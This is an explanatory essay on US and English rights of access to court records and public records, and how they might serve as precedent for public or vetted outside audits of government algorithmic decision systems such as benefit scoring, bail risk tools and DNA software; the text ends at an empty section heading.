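# Court-record access as a precedent for outside audits of government AI decision systems

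## How court files and public records are opened, and what an AI audit is

Court-record access is the legal right of people outside a lawsuit to read its court file. In the United States, members of the public can look up most cases, read what each side filed and see what the judge relied on. Anyone who wants part of the file kept secret has to give the judge a reason. Public-records laws, such as the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), open government agencies' files in a similar way.

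Government agencies increasingly rely on software to make decisions about people. *Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) describes American programs that allocate Medicaid benefits (public health insurance for people with low incomes), identify teachers to dismiss and help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Private companies supply many of these programs. When people ask how a program reached a decision about them, agencies often reply that they cannot disclose the method because it is proprietary. This raises the question of whether outsiders should be able to examine such software much as they can read a court file. Some people would open it to everyone, some would admit only vetted auditors, and others oppose any general right of access. The comparison with courts depends on how existing rights to court records work, and those rights are less complete than people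 tend to think.

A court record is a document that someone files with a court or that the court relies on to make a decision. Under the presumption of access, a court record is open to the public unless whoever wants it closed gives a sufficient reason. A court seals a record by ordering all or part of it closed to the public.

### Three routes to a file

The oldest right of access comes from the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nixon v. Warner Communications, Inc.* (1978). Prosecutors had played some 22 hours of President Nixon's White House recordings at the trial of several of his former advisers, and broadcasters wanted copies to air and sell. The Court recognized "a general right to inspect and copy public records and documents," including court files. A citizen's wish to keep "a watchful eye on the workings of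 public agencies" is reason enough, even if the citizen has no ownership interest in the document and doesn't need it as evidence.

The common-law right of access has limits. Judges had refused access when court files would be used to serve private spite, spread libel or reveal business information that could hurt a company's competitive position, and the Court left the decision to the trial judge's discretion. Although lawyers cite this case for the common-law right, the Court refused the broadcasters' request. Congress had already set up a procedure for government archivists to screen and release Nixon's recordings, and the Court considered that alternative the deciding factor against release. This reasoning matters to any legislature considering its own access scheme, because a statutory procedure can make judges less willing to grant access on their own.

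The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, gives the public a stronger but narrower right of access. The Free Speech Center, in *Press-Enterprise Co. v. Superior Court of California (1984, 1986)*, counts four cases in which the Supreme Court established a presumptive right to attend criminal trials and pretrial proceedings. The Court opened criminal trials to the public in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980). It struck down a state law that excluded the press and public while a minor testified about a sex offense in *Globe Newspaper v. Superior Court* (1982). *Press-Enterprise I* (1984) concerned jury selection, and *Press-Enterprise II* (1986) preliminary hearings, where a magistrate decides whether the evidence justifies a trial.

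Judges still use the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Press-Enterprise Co. v. Superior Court of California for the County of Riverside* (1986) to decide whether the public has a right of access to a proceeding. California had charged a nurse with murdering 12 patients by giving them massive doses of a heart drug. The magistrate closed the 41-day preliminary hearing to the public and afterwards refused a newspaper company's request for the transcript. The test has two parts, which lawyers call experience and logic: whether the press and public have historically had access to the place and process, and whether public access plays "a significant positive role" in making the process work. The justices held that the public had a right of access to preliminary hearings like this one because they met both conditions. Grand juries, the panels that decide in private whether to indict, meet neither,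 since they have traditionally met behind closed doors and depend on secrecy.

A process that passes the test is presumed open to the public. Whoever wants it closed must justify closure, and a judge can override the presumption only with specific findings that closure is "essential to preserve higher values" and that the order is no broader than necessary. California's highest court had let magistrates close a hearing if there was a "reasonable likelihood" of harm to the defendant's trial. The U.S. Supreme Court instead required a "substantial probability" of harm and a finding that no milder measure would protect the defendant.

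The test's question about history seems hard to satisfy for anything new, and whether the test covers decisions made by software is disputed. But a lack of history need not rule out a right of access. The Court noted in passing that judges in Iowa and Minnesota had extended the right to pretrial proceedings with no historical counterpart, because those proceedings mattered so much to the trial that followed.

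The two rights differ in practice when a legislature prefers secrecy. In *Globe Newspaper*, the Constitution overrode a statute. A legislature can override the common-law right more easily. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Open Courts Compendium* (2021), a lawyers' guide to access rights, gives the example of a 2020 ruling from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court held that Congress had displaced the common-law presumption for surveillance orders that let the government collect metadata about calls, emails and text messages. Trial judges still had to weigh the reasons for keeping those orders sealed, but without a starting preference for openness.

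The Supreme Court has never decided how far the First Amendment right of access extends to civil cases, or to documents as distinct from courtrooms. Its explicit holdings cover only criminal trials and proceedings that resemble them, as Ardia (2017) stresses in *Court Transparency and the First Amendment*, though it is commonly assumed that the Constitution opens the courts in general. The gap is large because courts now do so little of their work at trial that an outsider who can watch trials but cannot read motions will miss almost all of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Bring Judicial Transparency Into the Internet Age* reports that fewer than 1 percent of federal civil suits reach trial, and that more than 97 percent of federal criminal sentences in fiscal year 2023 followed a guilty plea.

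According to a 2021 count by the Reporters Committee, every federal appeals court to consider the matter had found a qualified First Amendment right of access to civil trials and their related proceedings and records. Six of the eight justices who took part in *Richmond Newspapers* had indicated that they would agree about civil trials. Courts agree less about particular kinds of documents. On search-warrant papers, for example, one appeals court found no right of access during an ongoing investigation, another found only a common-law right, and a third found a constitutional one.

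Ardia is more pessimistic about the same case law, and he opens with a strong example. A woman sued her employer, alleging that it had fired her for having an abortion. The case ran for seven years without appearing on a public docket, and outsiders learned of it only because the appeals court published an opinion. In that opinion, the court upheld the secrecy, although the trial judge had given the public no notice and made no findings to justify it. The Supreme Court declined to hear a legal publisher's challenge. A general right to see civil records seems well established in the lower courts, but someone outside the case cannot count on it for any given file.

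Public-records statutes are the third route. FOIA covers the files of federal agencies. Peters's *Reimagining Access Rights*, which describes American access law as a patchwork, notes that FOIA does not apply to the federal courts, though some state equivalents do cover court records. Under FOIA, anyone can generally request records that an agency holds, without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and it must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. A requester who is refused can sue, and the judge reviews the decision afresh, with the agency bearing the burden of justifying it. Every state has a similar law.

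Two of the federal exemptions matter most for software. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Exemption 5 protects, among other things, an agency's internal deliberations. An agency's label does not settle whether a record is secret. In August 2026, a New York judge held that public agencies cannot "immunize" a settlement agreement from release by calling it confidential (Baumbach, 2026, *Nassau judge rules Long Island fire district must turn over court records*).

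Bloch-Wehba points out that these statutes are relevant to audits because people can request records about decisions that don't affect them. A claimant who loses benefits can sue for an explanation of that one decision, but a newspaper or a university can ask for the agency's records on the whole program, so that claimants with little money don't have to obtain them themselves.

### One request from start to finish

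A request for a court record usually begins with the docket, the court's numbered list of everything filed in a case. Federal dockets are online through a system called PACER, which charges users to search and read. *Court Records Should Be Free* (Mullin, 2026) criticizes this practice. The docket often lists even sealed documents, with a number, a date and a word or two of description, so readers can tell what to ask for.

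The suit over the government's removal of Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador shows the usual sequence. In late April 2025 the government filed a sealed motion, along with notice of a document meant for the judge alone, and the court held a hearing on April 30. More than a dozen news organizations then moved to intervene, meaning they asked to join the case only to have its records opened. According to the order in *Abrego Garcia v. Noem* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, they sought a set of filings, identified by docket number, and the transcript of the hearing. Both sides responded, and the news organizations replied.

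On June 4, Judge Paula Xinis agreed that the public has a presumptive common-law right to court records, "overcome only when outweighed by competing interests," and reviewed the material on that basis. According to CBS News, one of the organizations that had requested access, she released seven records on the public docket, one of them redacted, with passages blacked out. She also released part of the transcript, with further redactions to protect potentially classified or otherwise sensitive material. The news organizations had no stake in the underlying suit, and the process took about five weeks from the hearing.

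A ruling from October 2026 shows what this weighing involves. Federal prosecutors in upstate New York had charged a dairy worker with assaulting an officer, dropped the case five days before trial and asked the judge to seal parts of the record that might explain why. The Syracuse newspaper objected, and its editorial board described the outcome in the Free Speech Center's *We sued the government over your right to see court records* (2026). Prosecutors argued that an officer's privacy outweighed the public interest in his social media posts. The judge disagreed, reasoning that signs of possible bias matter to the public when an officer exercises government authority and testifies in criminal cases. He still limited the release to protect grand jury secrecy and the officers' privacy. Although this account comes from the winning side, it describes the same approach as in the Maryland case: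 the judge considered each reason for secrecy separately and opened what those reasons did not cover.

The standard way to ask a court to open a sealed file is to intervene formally, though many judges will also act on a letter. *Courtrooms too Confidential* (Lee, 2026) describes one such request. In July 2026 Lee, a reporter who covers courts in a dozen districts, noticed an entry marked only "SEALED" on the public calendar of the federal court in Brooklyn. PACER gave just the case number, and he wrote to the judge the same day. The judge opened a new public case for the request, put the letter on its docket as the first document and had federal prosecutors reply. Lee calls the judge's response nearly unique.

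### Papers that the parties only exchange

Before trial, each side in a lawsuit can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath, a stage called discovery. The parties exchange this material between themselves, and much of it never reaches the court. The presumption of access does not apply to material exchanged this way.

The reasons come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). The leader of a small religious group, the Aquarian Foundation, had sued two newspapers for defamation. In discovery, the newspapers demanded information about the group's finances, donors and members. The group resisted, and its members described threats and assaults against people associated with it. The trial judge ordered the group to identify its donors for the previous five years and the amounts they gave, but also issued a protective order, which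 lets the parties or their experts see confidential material on condition that they do not pass it on. The newspapers could use the information to defend themselves in the case but could not print it.

All nine justices upheld the order. They reasoned that the newspapers had the information only because a court procedure had forced the other side to disclose it, and that the legislature that created the procedure could attach conditions. Pretrial questioning had never been open to the public. Much of what it brings up has little to do with the dispute, and some of it could damage the reputation or privacy of people who are not parties. The order also left the newspapers free to publish the same facts if they learned them some other way. A judge therefore needs only "good cause" to issue a protective order, a much lower standard than for closing a courtroom.

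The public's claim to see a document grows once a party attaches it to a motion and asks the judge to act on it, because the document then becomes part of the basis for an act of government. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia presumes public access to material filed with pretrial motions, except motions about discovery. The claim is stronger when the judge has relied on the document. The Reporters Committee's *AAUP v. Rubio* describes two news outlets' request for sealed exhibits from an August 2025 trial over the government's treatment of student protesters. The outlets can point to a ruling that relied heavily on those exhibits.

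The distinction between filed documents and unfiled discovery favors companies that sell software to government. If a company gives its source code to the other side's expert under a protective order and nobody files it, the code never becomes a court record, even if it strongly influenced the settlement. Public bodies have somewhat less freedom to keep discovery private. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati threw out a protective order that had stopped local governments from sharing with the press and public opioid data they had received from the federal government in discovery.

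### The English approach

In *Nixon*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted American law with an old English practice that let people see a document only if they had a property interest in it or needed it for a lawsuit. English law has since become much more open. The current authority is *Cape Intermediate Holdings v Dring* (2019), in which a support group for asbestos victims asked for the papers from an asbestos trial that the parties had settled before judgment. The UK Supreme Court held that judges can let outsiders see documents that the parties placed before the court, including ones the judge never read. Court rules entitle anyone to a few basic papers, such as the formal statements of each side's case. Applicants have no automatic right to anything else, and must show why they want the documents and how access would advance open justice. The judge then weighs those reasons against any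 harm that access might cause and the trouble of providing the documents.

A two-year pilot scheme that began on January 1, 2026 reverses the default for some papers in three courts that handle large business disputes: the Commercial Court, the London Circuit Commercial Court and the Financial List. After a public hearing in these courts, the parties must place written arguments, witness statements and expert reports on the part of the electronic file that outsiders can search, unless the judge orders otherwise. The scheme does not cover the Administrative Court, which hears challenges to government decisions, so someone who wanted the papers from a case about a benefits algorithm would still have to apply and give reasons.

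### AI decision systems and the ways to audit them

An AI decision system is software that makes or shapes a public body's decision about a person. The term covers machine learning, where a program derives its own rules from past cases, and also fixed formulas that an official could in principle work through on paper. It includes fixed formulas because, as Bloch-Wehba found in 2020, simple programs could be as hard to inspect as complex ones if a vendor's contract prevented it. She traced the secrecy around these systems to the automation of government work and its transfer to private companies.

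A program that screens housing benefit claims might give each new claim a risk score from 0 to 100. Claims that score above 70 go to an investigator, who delays payment while checking them. An official still makes the final decision, but the program influences it, because the claimants it flags wait longer and face questions that others do not.

A third-party audit is an examination of such a system by someone independent of both the public body that uses it and the vendor that built it. The auditor might be a university researcher, a newspaper, a campaign group or a specialist firm. The agency's own quality checks and the vendor's testing do not count. An audit also differs from a claimant's appeal because it examines how the system treats claimants in general, while an appeal concerns whether one decision was right.

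Auditors can get four kinds of access, and each would let them learn different things about the housing program.

Document access covers manuals, contracts, specifications and test reports, but not the system itself. An auditor could learn from these documents which facts about a claimant feed into the score, who chose the threshold of 70, and whether anyone tested the program before the agency started using it. The documents describe what the system is supposed to do, but the working program may differ.

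Outcome data are records of what the system decided about each person and, where known, whether the decision was right. Suppose the program flagged 500 claims from single parents and 500 from couples, and investigators found a real problem in 50 of the single parents' claims and 150 of the couples'. Then 90 percent of the single parents' flagged claims were flagged wrongly, compared with 70 percent of the couples'. The auditor can tell from this that flags are wrong more often for single parents, but not why. The auditor also cannot tell how many bad claims the program missed unless somebody investigated a sample of the claims it did not flag.

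Query access lets an auditor feed chosen inputs to the system and see its outputs. The auditor could submit two invented claims that are identical except that one comes from a single parent, then compare the scores. Repeating this with other details shows which facts affect the score and by how much, without anyone revealing how the program works.

Inside access means the auditor can examine the source code, the training data (the past cases from which a machine-learning program derived its rules) or the model weights (the numbers that store those rules). The auditor might find that the code mistakenly counts the same missed rent payment twice, or that the training cases came mostly from neighborhoods investigators were already watching.

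Inside access does not always tell an auditor more than the other three kinds of access. An auditor with the complete source code but no outcome data would know how the program computes a score, but not whom it had flagged. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, ties access to the question being studied. Under this approach, input and output data may be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a system has produced unlawful discrimination. Other inquiries could require records of design decisions, the chance to run the evaluator's own inputs, or components of the model itself.

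Document access resembles the rights described above, which let outsiders obtain papers from a court file or through a public-records request. Outcome data are records too, so an agency that keeps them may have to release them, although claimants' privacy will often be an obstacle. Query access has no close counterpart in a courthouse, where an outsider can read what others have filed but cannot ask new questions. Inside access most resembles the access litigants get to each other's material under a protective order.

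That resemblance extends to the conditions on access. NTIA warns that outside access can expose trade secrets and personal data and weaken the controls that prevent misuse of a system, and it concludes that researchers need vetting before they see certain components. Vetted access is limited to people who meet set conditions and accept duties of confidentiality, and it can apply to any of the four kinds. For instance, the housing agency could publish its manual and test reports on its website but show the claim records only to auditors who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

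## The case for opening government AI systems to everyone

In her 2020 article, Bloch-Wehba makes a detailed legal argument for opening government decision software to everyone, not just to auditors who promise confidentiality. Her premise is that a government's method of deciding belongs to the public. A claimant whose benefits fall can demand reasons under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedure before a government takes away something a person has a right to. But other claimants, possible future claimants, their lawyers and social workers, and taxpayers also have a stake in how the program works, and Bloch-Wehba treats their interest as independent of the claimant's. If she is right, people should not have to be party to a dispute to find out how the system decides.

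Bloch-Wehba thinks many scholars gave up on disclosure too early. They had concluded that it was of little use, because trade-secret law protected the code and few of the people affected could understand it anyway, so they proposed audits, impact statements or reverse engineering instead. She also responds to the objection that public scrutiny would add little if risk scores are, as their supporters claim, more accurate and objective than human judgment. She argues that a reputation for objectivity makes scrutiny more necessary, because officials can disclaim responsibility for a decision by saying that they only adopted a neutral recommendation.

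### What a public right would add to lawsuits

Most people who have challenged these systems in court are criminal defendants, people with disabilities or public employees such as teachers. A public right of access would spare them the cost of forcing disclosure. It would also help because litigants often have good reasons to avoid publicity, even when they can afford to force disclosure. A defendant may not want a future employer or landlord to learn of the case, and someone claiming medical benefits may want to protect their health records. Many settle, plead guilty, or agree to keep quiet in exchange for seeing the vendor's material. The public learns little from a challenge that ends this way, even if the claimant gets everything they asked for.

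Bloch-Wehba also argues that secrecy clauses in government contracts are legally suspect when an agency uses them to sign away access that a statute gives the public. The Arnold Foundation, for example, offered jurisdictions a free tool for scoring defendants before trial, the Public Safety Assessment, but each had to agree not to treat it as an ordinary public record. ShotSpotter, which sells gunshot detection to police, sent cities a memo urging them not to release its data after journalists and researchers began asking for it. Connecticut forbids contracts that impair the public's right to records, and a court there upheld a finding that an agency had broken the state's records law by acquiring a computer system that interfered with records requests.

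Agencies also have bargaining power, since many of these vendors sell mainly or only to governments. A 2019 Washington State bill proposed to use that power by banning nondisclosure clauses in contracts for automated decision systems and requiring vendors to let state agencies and third parties inspect the systems.

Bloch-Wehba also wants agencies to publish explanations of how their systems work before anyone asks. FOIA already requires federal agencies to post some of their rules, procedures and policy statements. She points to a 2018 New York City law that required a task force to work out how the public could "meaningfully assess" the city's systems. This is a proposal for reform, and she acknowledges that existing law does not require agencies to publish such explanations.

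In a 2020 review for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, Tom Simmons called Bloch-Wehba's approach "a uniquely practical solution." She is more guarded, writing that neither public-records law nor the First Amendment provides a clear answer to the problem of proprietary software in government.

### When a vendor's software counts as an agency's record

FOIA covers only records that an agency controls. To determine control, judges look at what the record's creator intended, whether the agency can use and dispose of the record, and how much the agency has used it and integrated it into its own files. They give most weight to whether the agency has read or relied on the record, because the public would learn nothing about how government decides from a document that nobody in government used. Bloch-Wehba infers that software an agency relies on to make decisions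 about people should generally be a public record, regardless of the license terms.

Bloch-Wehba's inference would make only some of what a government buys a public record. In 1996 a federal court held that the Justice Department did not control a legal research database it had licensed from the publisher West, reasoning that releasing it would not serve FOIA's purposes. She borrows that ruling's wording to say that material should be public if it affects an agency's "structure, operation, or decision-making procedures." In the housing example, the program that scores the claims would be public, but the word processor that prints the agency's letters would not.

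The argument is weaker when the agency never receives the program. A vendor can keep the software on its own servers and use it to score claims the agency sends. Houston's school district, for example, had no access to the company algorithm it used to rate teachers. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that data a private organization generated, owned and held were not agency records, even though federal grants had paid for the work. Bloch-Wehba doubts that this reasoning should protect organizations that make decisions about constitutional rights, and she notes that some state courts have refused to let governments escape their records laws by outsourcing. But when she wrote, courts had rarely faced requests for software central to an agency's decisions, so her reading was largely untested. Even a record the agency controls may fall under the trade-secret exemption, which the Supreme Court widened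 in 2019.

### Why a model in use is not deliberation

An agency might also argue that a model is part of the internal deliberations that Exemption 5 protects. The exemption excludes facts and covers only material that comes before a decision, so an agency loses the protection once it adopts or relies on that material. Bloch-Wehba argues that a scoring model in daily use is unlikely to qualify, because it contains more fact than opinion and the agency has already adopted its results.

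Two rulings support disclosing records about government models. In a 2006 case, the Massachusetts attorney general sought records about a proprietary computer model that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had used to forecast the costs and benefits of different pollution rules. The agency said that releasing them would expose its deliberations. The court called the model an "investigative technique utilized to generate raw data," and observed that any investigator's choice of questions reveals something about what the investigator thinks is important. In Illinois, a newspaper asked how the Cook County assessor valued property for tax. The office used a statistical model to compare similar properties, and analysts then adjusted the results, but the court still found that the records were factual. Many agencies use scores in much the same way, with a person reviewing the software's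 output. According to Bloch-Wehba, no court had accepted the deliberation argument for an automated decision system as of early 2020.

Those rulings concern the method, and an agency might have a better argument for withholding individual scores. If a housing investigator sees a score of 74 and clears the claim anyway, the agency could say that the score was only advice it chose not to follow. An auditor measuring how often the program is wrong would need those scores.

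### Risk scores at bail and sentencing

For criminal cases, Bloch-Wehba relies on the First Amendment. Federal appeals courts have applied the presumption of openness to bail hearings, and one reasoned that a decision to jail someone presumed innocent is of "major importance to the administration of justice." Courts have also opened sentencing hearings and related documents, partly because public attention discourages prosecutors and judges from obtaining guilty pleas by trickery or imposing arbitrary sentences.

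Judges at both kinds of hearing now consult risk scores, which use facts such as age and criminal history to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Bloch-Wehba argues that if the hearing has to be open, the method behind the score has to be open too. Someone in the public gallery who hears that a defendant scored 8 out of 10 doesn't know what the judge relied on.

A court could accept her whole argument about hearings and still refuse to extend it to the software. The precedents she cites gave outsiders access to courtrooms or to papers connected with a hearing. A judge using a proprietary risk tool may see only the score and the answers that went into it. If nobody files the code, a court could hold that the public has a right to see only what the judge saw. Ardia's warning about how little the Supreme Court has explicitly decided matters less for bail and sentencing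 than elsewhere, because they are part of the criminal process. The constitutional argument has much less support when an agency cuts someone's benefits without involving a court.

### Programs that produce trial evidence

In *The First Amendment Case for Public Access to Secret Algorithms*, Eidelman (2018) makes a narrower claim that fits more easily into existing law. Eidelman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), writes about programs that produce evidence for prosecutors. Her main example is probabilistic genotyping, which analyzes small, degraded samples containing several people's DNA. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the sample fits two explanations: that the suspect contributed to it, or that other people did. She likens traditional DNA analysis to looking at a photograph, and probabilistic genotyping to relying on an investigator's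 composite sketch. The result depends on assumptions, such as how many people's DNA is in the sample, and these differ between programs.

The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, which she signed in July 2018, sets out her constitutional argument step by step. California prosecutors wanted to use results from a program called STRmix against a defendant, Florencio Dominguez, without disclosing its source code. It is settled that criminal trials are open, and the ACLU argued that a right to attend a proceeding entails a right to the materials essential to it. The brief compares this to a federal appeals court ruling on executions by lethal injection. The court held that the public may watch from the moment guards bring the prisoner into the chamber, because complications can arise during the preparations and people would otherwise have to take the prison's word for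 what happened. The ACLU argued that people who see only a program's final number are in the same position.

The brief addresses the historical half of the *Press-Enterprise* test by citing research by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who found that early courts made witnesses in criminal trials disclose trade secrets. It also argues that openness helps because defense lawyers rarely have the time or money to examine complex software. Outside experts may have both, and by comparing many cases they may notice an error that no single case would reveal. Eidelman's *Secret Algorithms Are Deciding Criminal Trials* (2017) adds that vendors' commercial incentives are a reason for suspicion, because a vendor's most likely customer is the prosecution, which will probably be happiest with a program that finds matches.

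The prosecutors objected that this reasoning would force them to disclose Microsoft Excel's source code whenever they used a spreadsheet to prove a financial crime. The ACLU replied that the spreadsheet's formulas would be relevant, and that STRmix's code corresponds to those formulas, not to Excel. This exchange concerned what the defendant could see, but it suggests that public access could also sensibly be limited to the rules that produced the result, without all the general-purpose software underneath.

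The ACLU concedes in its brief that code the defense receives only in discovery may stay private. It also concedes that a judge could seal code in the record, though it doubts that a company's commercial interest alone would justify this. These limits would exclude a great many criminal cases, because so few reach trial. If a defendant pleads guilty before anyone argues about the software in court, the public gets no access to the code. Despite these limits, the ACLU repeated the argument in a later criminal case, in a brief joined by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (EFF and ACLU, 2020).

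### Companies that do government work

*Keeping the New Governors Accountable* (Baranetsky, 2019) makes the most far-reaching proposal, which is to apply the constitutional right of access directly to technology companies that carry out government functions. Baranetsky is a lawyer who has litigated to open court records about Facebook.

The First Amendment ordinarily binds only governments, but courts sometimes treat a private company as if it were one. Baranetsky lists four tests for this: whether the company performs a public function, acts jointly with the government, is compelled by the government to act, or has close enough ties to it. Her model is *Marsh v. Alabama*, in which the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a company-owned town. She sees a modern equivalent in companies that supply surveillance tools to police, store government records and calculate health benefits.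 She would open their records on criminal justice and on decisions about benefits and other civil rights. She would also open the records of bodies that companies set up to act like courts, such as the board that Facebook was then planning, which would rule on what users may post.

Baranetsky admits that there is no historical precedent for extending the right of access directly to institutions outside government, and that some courts have refused to treat companies like Facebook as state actors. She answers that courts have already extended the right beyond the judiciary, for example to administrative fact-finding hearings and city council meetings. In her view, the right matters most where power is concentrated and other checks are missing. Her case is fairly persuasive for a contractor whose program sets a disabled person's care budget, since the company does work the law assigns to a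 public agency. It is much weaker for a social network. A legislature could reach the contractors more simply by extending public-records law to them, and Baranetsky also supports such statutes.

### The objection to protective orders

When a litigant needs to see proprietary software, courts often compromise by allowing access under a protective order. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court held that defendants who show a particular need can get the source code of novel DNA software (Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, 2021). According to LexBlog, the court made disclosure subject to a protective order.

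Bloch-Wehba calls this approach "atomized disclosure." Her example comes from Idaho, where people with disabilities challenged the state's secret formula for setting their care budgets. The state offered to show them the formula if they agreed to discuss it only in their own appeals and court cases, but they refused.

She objects that such an arrangement bars recipients from sharing what they learn. The breathalyzer maker Dräger, for instance, will disclose its source code in any criminal case, but only under a protective order. The same code may matter in hundreds or thousands of cases, yet a defense team that finds a fault can't freely warn the others. When two experts presented a report on flaws in the code to a convention of drunk-driving defense lawyers in 2017, the company sent them a cease-and-desist letter, although the report contained none of the code. Protective orders also tend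 to leave excessive secrecy claims unchallenged, because litigants who already have the material have little reason to dispute them.

Bloch-Wehba accepts that medical information may need to stay private and that people might game a system that was too open. But she finds it hard to see what interest could justify hiding the method of a government decision. Her concession about gaming is in tension with that conclusion, because people game a system by learning its method. If the housing agency published every factor in its score and the threshold of 70, a dishonest claimant could adjust a claim to score 69. The risk is much smaller for a formula that sets care budgets from an assessor's findings, which claimants can't easily change. The case for opening the method to everyone is therefore stronger for systems that allocate benefits than for systems that look for fraud.

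### Missing records and systems that outsiders cannot run

A right to records helps only if the records exist. Bloch-Wehba acknowledges that neither FOIA nor the First Amendment requires a government to create new records or explain its policies. If the housing agency never compared its error rates for single parents and couples, a records request won't produce that comparison, and outsiders could calculate it only if they could get the outcome data. An agency that tests nothing and writes little down has little to disclose, yet it may be the one that most needs an audit. Bloch-Wehba therefore agrees with the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman that governments should require more documentation of the systems they use.

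Machine-learning systems are harder to audit from records alone. Bloch-Wehba left them for later work, writing in 2020 that governments had not yet adopted machine learning widely. A document can set out a fixed formula in full, so a reader can see, for example, that a missed rent payment adds ten points. A machine-learning model's weights are also a record, but a reader cannot tell from a long list of numbers why one claim scored 74. Finding out usually requires running the model with different inputs.

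A right to obtain records does not include the right to query a system. Experts with query access can also change a program's settings and check its answers on test cases (Lacambra 2018). The ACLU brief lists similar steps as normal practice in software audits, starting with compiling the source code into a working program. If an agency released everything these steps require, outsiders could run their own copy.

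Even people with a court order have struggled to get a working system whose code they can read. In *U.S. v. Ellis*, a case involving the DNA program TrueAllele, defense experts had access to two computers (Matthews 2022). One held a working copy of the program, but they could not see its inner workings. The other held the source code, but they could not assemble it into a working system, even though the court order covered the other software it depended on. Someone making a public-records request would be in a weaker position, because the agency has to release only the files it controls. To test a system that the vendor runs, outsiders would need a separate right of inspection, like the one in the Washington State bill.

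## The case for access limited to vetted auditors

Supporters of vetted access base their model on the expert who inspects confidential evidence under a protective order and then reports on it, rather than on the public court file. In the housing example, an accredited auditor could read the scoring rules, submit invented claims and compare the scores with claimants' records. The auditor would learn that the threshold is 70 without revealing it to dishonest claimants.

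### Qualified transparency

The idea developed in a debate about internet companies. Pasquale (2010), in *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, argued for "qualified transparency" for search engines and internet service providers, which kept their ranking and traffic-management methods secret. One of his examples is a business owner whose website fell in Google's rankings before the Christmas shopping season. Google suggested that he might have hired someone who broke its rules, but would not tell him which rules.

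Pasquale thinks the usual excuse for this silence has some merit. People who learn how a ranking works can change their behavior to exploit it, whereas publishing a scientific finding doesn't change how molecules behave. He would therefore keep the formula from the public but show it to regulators who could tell whether the company was ranking sites honestly.

Pasquale proposed a standing council of lawyers, engineers and programmers. It would investigate complaints from competitors and the public, issue reports, and pass unresolved cases to federal regulators. Its experts could examine a company's confidential material together in "reading rooms," perhaps over several days, without taking any of it away. He compares these rooms to the restrictive protective orders that some courts use in trade-secret disputes.

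Pasquale preferred a permanent body because lawsuits are a poor way to examine algorithms. Few litigants can afford to examine a complex algorithm, each court starts from scratch, and a company may have deleted the relevant data before a dispute arises. In one contested congressional election, voting machines recorded no choice on some 18,000 ballots. The manufacturer used trade-secret law to block any examination of its machines, and the case ended without an explanation. Pasquale also warned that very restrictive protective orders can obstruct accountability much as outright secrecy does.

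In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale (2015) doubts that disclosure alone is enough. A company can answer a request with 30 million pages and leave the investigator to search them, and financial firms have responded to disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated. An expert who can question the engineers and test the system is harder to mislead this way. Pasquale still wants much more openness than exists now, and thinks regulators should sometimes limit complexity.

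Pasquale's model needs changing to fit government software. A regulator that inspects Google is independent of Google, but a government that appoints the inspectors of its own benefits program is partly inspecting itself. Pasquale acknowledges a similar worry by quoting David Levine, a legal scholar who studied disputes over voting-machine software and found it "dubious" that a body the government controls or designates could adequately protect the public's interests. Whoever grants auditors access would therefore have to be independent of the agencies that use the systems.

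### Protective orders as an answer to trade secrets

A vendor may object that even one outside inspector puts its trade secrets at risk. Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* answers this objection for criminal cases. At least 21 states have a trade-secret privilege in their rules of evidence, which can let an owner withhold information from a court case. Software developers have claimed trade secrets to refuse defendants' subpoenas, sometimes even when the defendants offered to keep the material under seal and a protective order. In one California case, a defense attorney who had 30 years' experience and had never violated a court order failed to get access.

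Wexler argues that a trade-secret privilege should not exist in criminal proceedings. Courts already use protective orders for other sensitive evidence, such as witnesses' medical records, and she would give trade secrets that protection "and nothing more." She also argues that the privilege gives owners more protection than trade-secret law does. That law mainly stops people from stealing or misusing a secret, and a defense expert who examines the code and keeps it confidential does neither.

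The federal government's practice supports her. An article from the Department of Justice explains how prosecutors obtain "bullet-proof" protective orders when they charge someone with stealing a trade secret. If a court order can protect a secret while the person accused of stealing it is on trial, it should usually be able to protect one shown to an accredited auditor.

Vendors have good reason to fear public disclosure. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a Texas suit in which the company WorldVue tried to enforce its trade secrets. WorldVue's lawyers withdrew the document containing the evidence of those secrets, and the judge then ruled against the company, which has appealed. The firm advises that anyone claiming a trade secret has to keep it secret, using tools such as sealing and protective orders. Confidential inspection lets a vendor do that, so the vendor has weaker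 reasons to refuse an auditor than to refuse publication.

The inspection can begin before a ruling on whether the material is secret. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, advises courts to order protection once a party has credibly identified the specific information at stake. An audit law could likewise let the vendor mark particular files as confidential and the auditor start work on them immediately.

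But a criminal defendant has a much stronger claim than an auditor, because the defendant may go to prison. Wexler's argument shows that confidentiality orders can meet most trade-secret objections, but it doesn't show that outsiders are entitled to inspect anything. A legislature would have to create that right. Giving a defendant access also doesn't settle the public's claim, and the EFF and ACLU brief argues for access for both.

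Courts also supervise these orders less closely than the model suggests. A study of protective orders, reviewed in Jotwell, drew on more than two million civil docket sheets and found that orders the parties agree on are more common, and get less scrutiny, than the people who write court rules assume. An agency and its vendor might both want broad secrecy, so an audit law would need to provide for someone to argue for the public when the two set the terms.

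### How secure research rooms work

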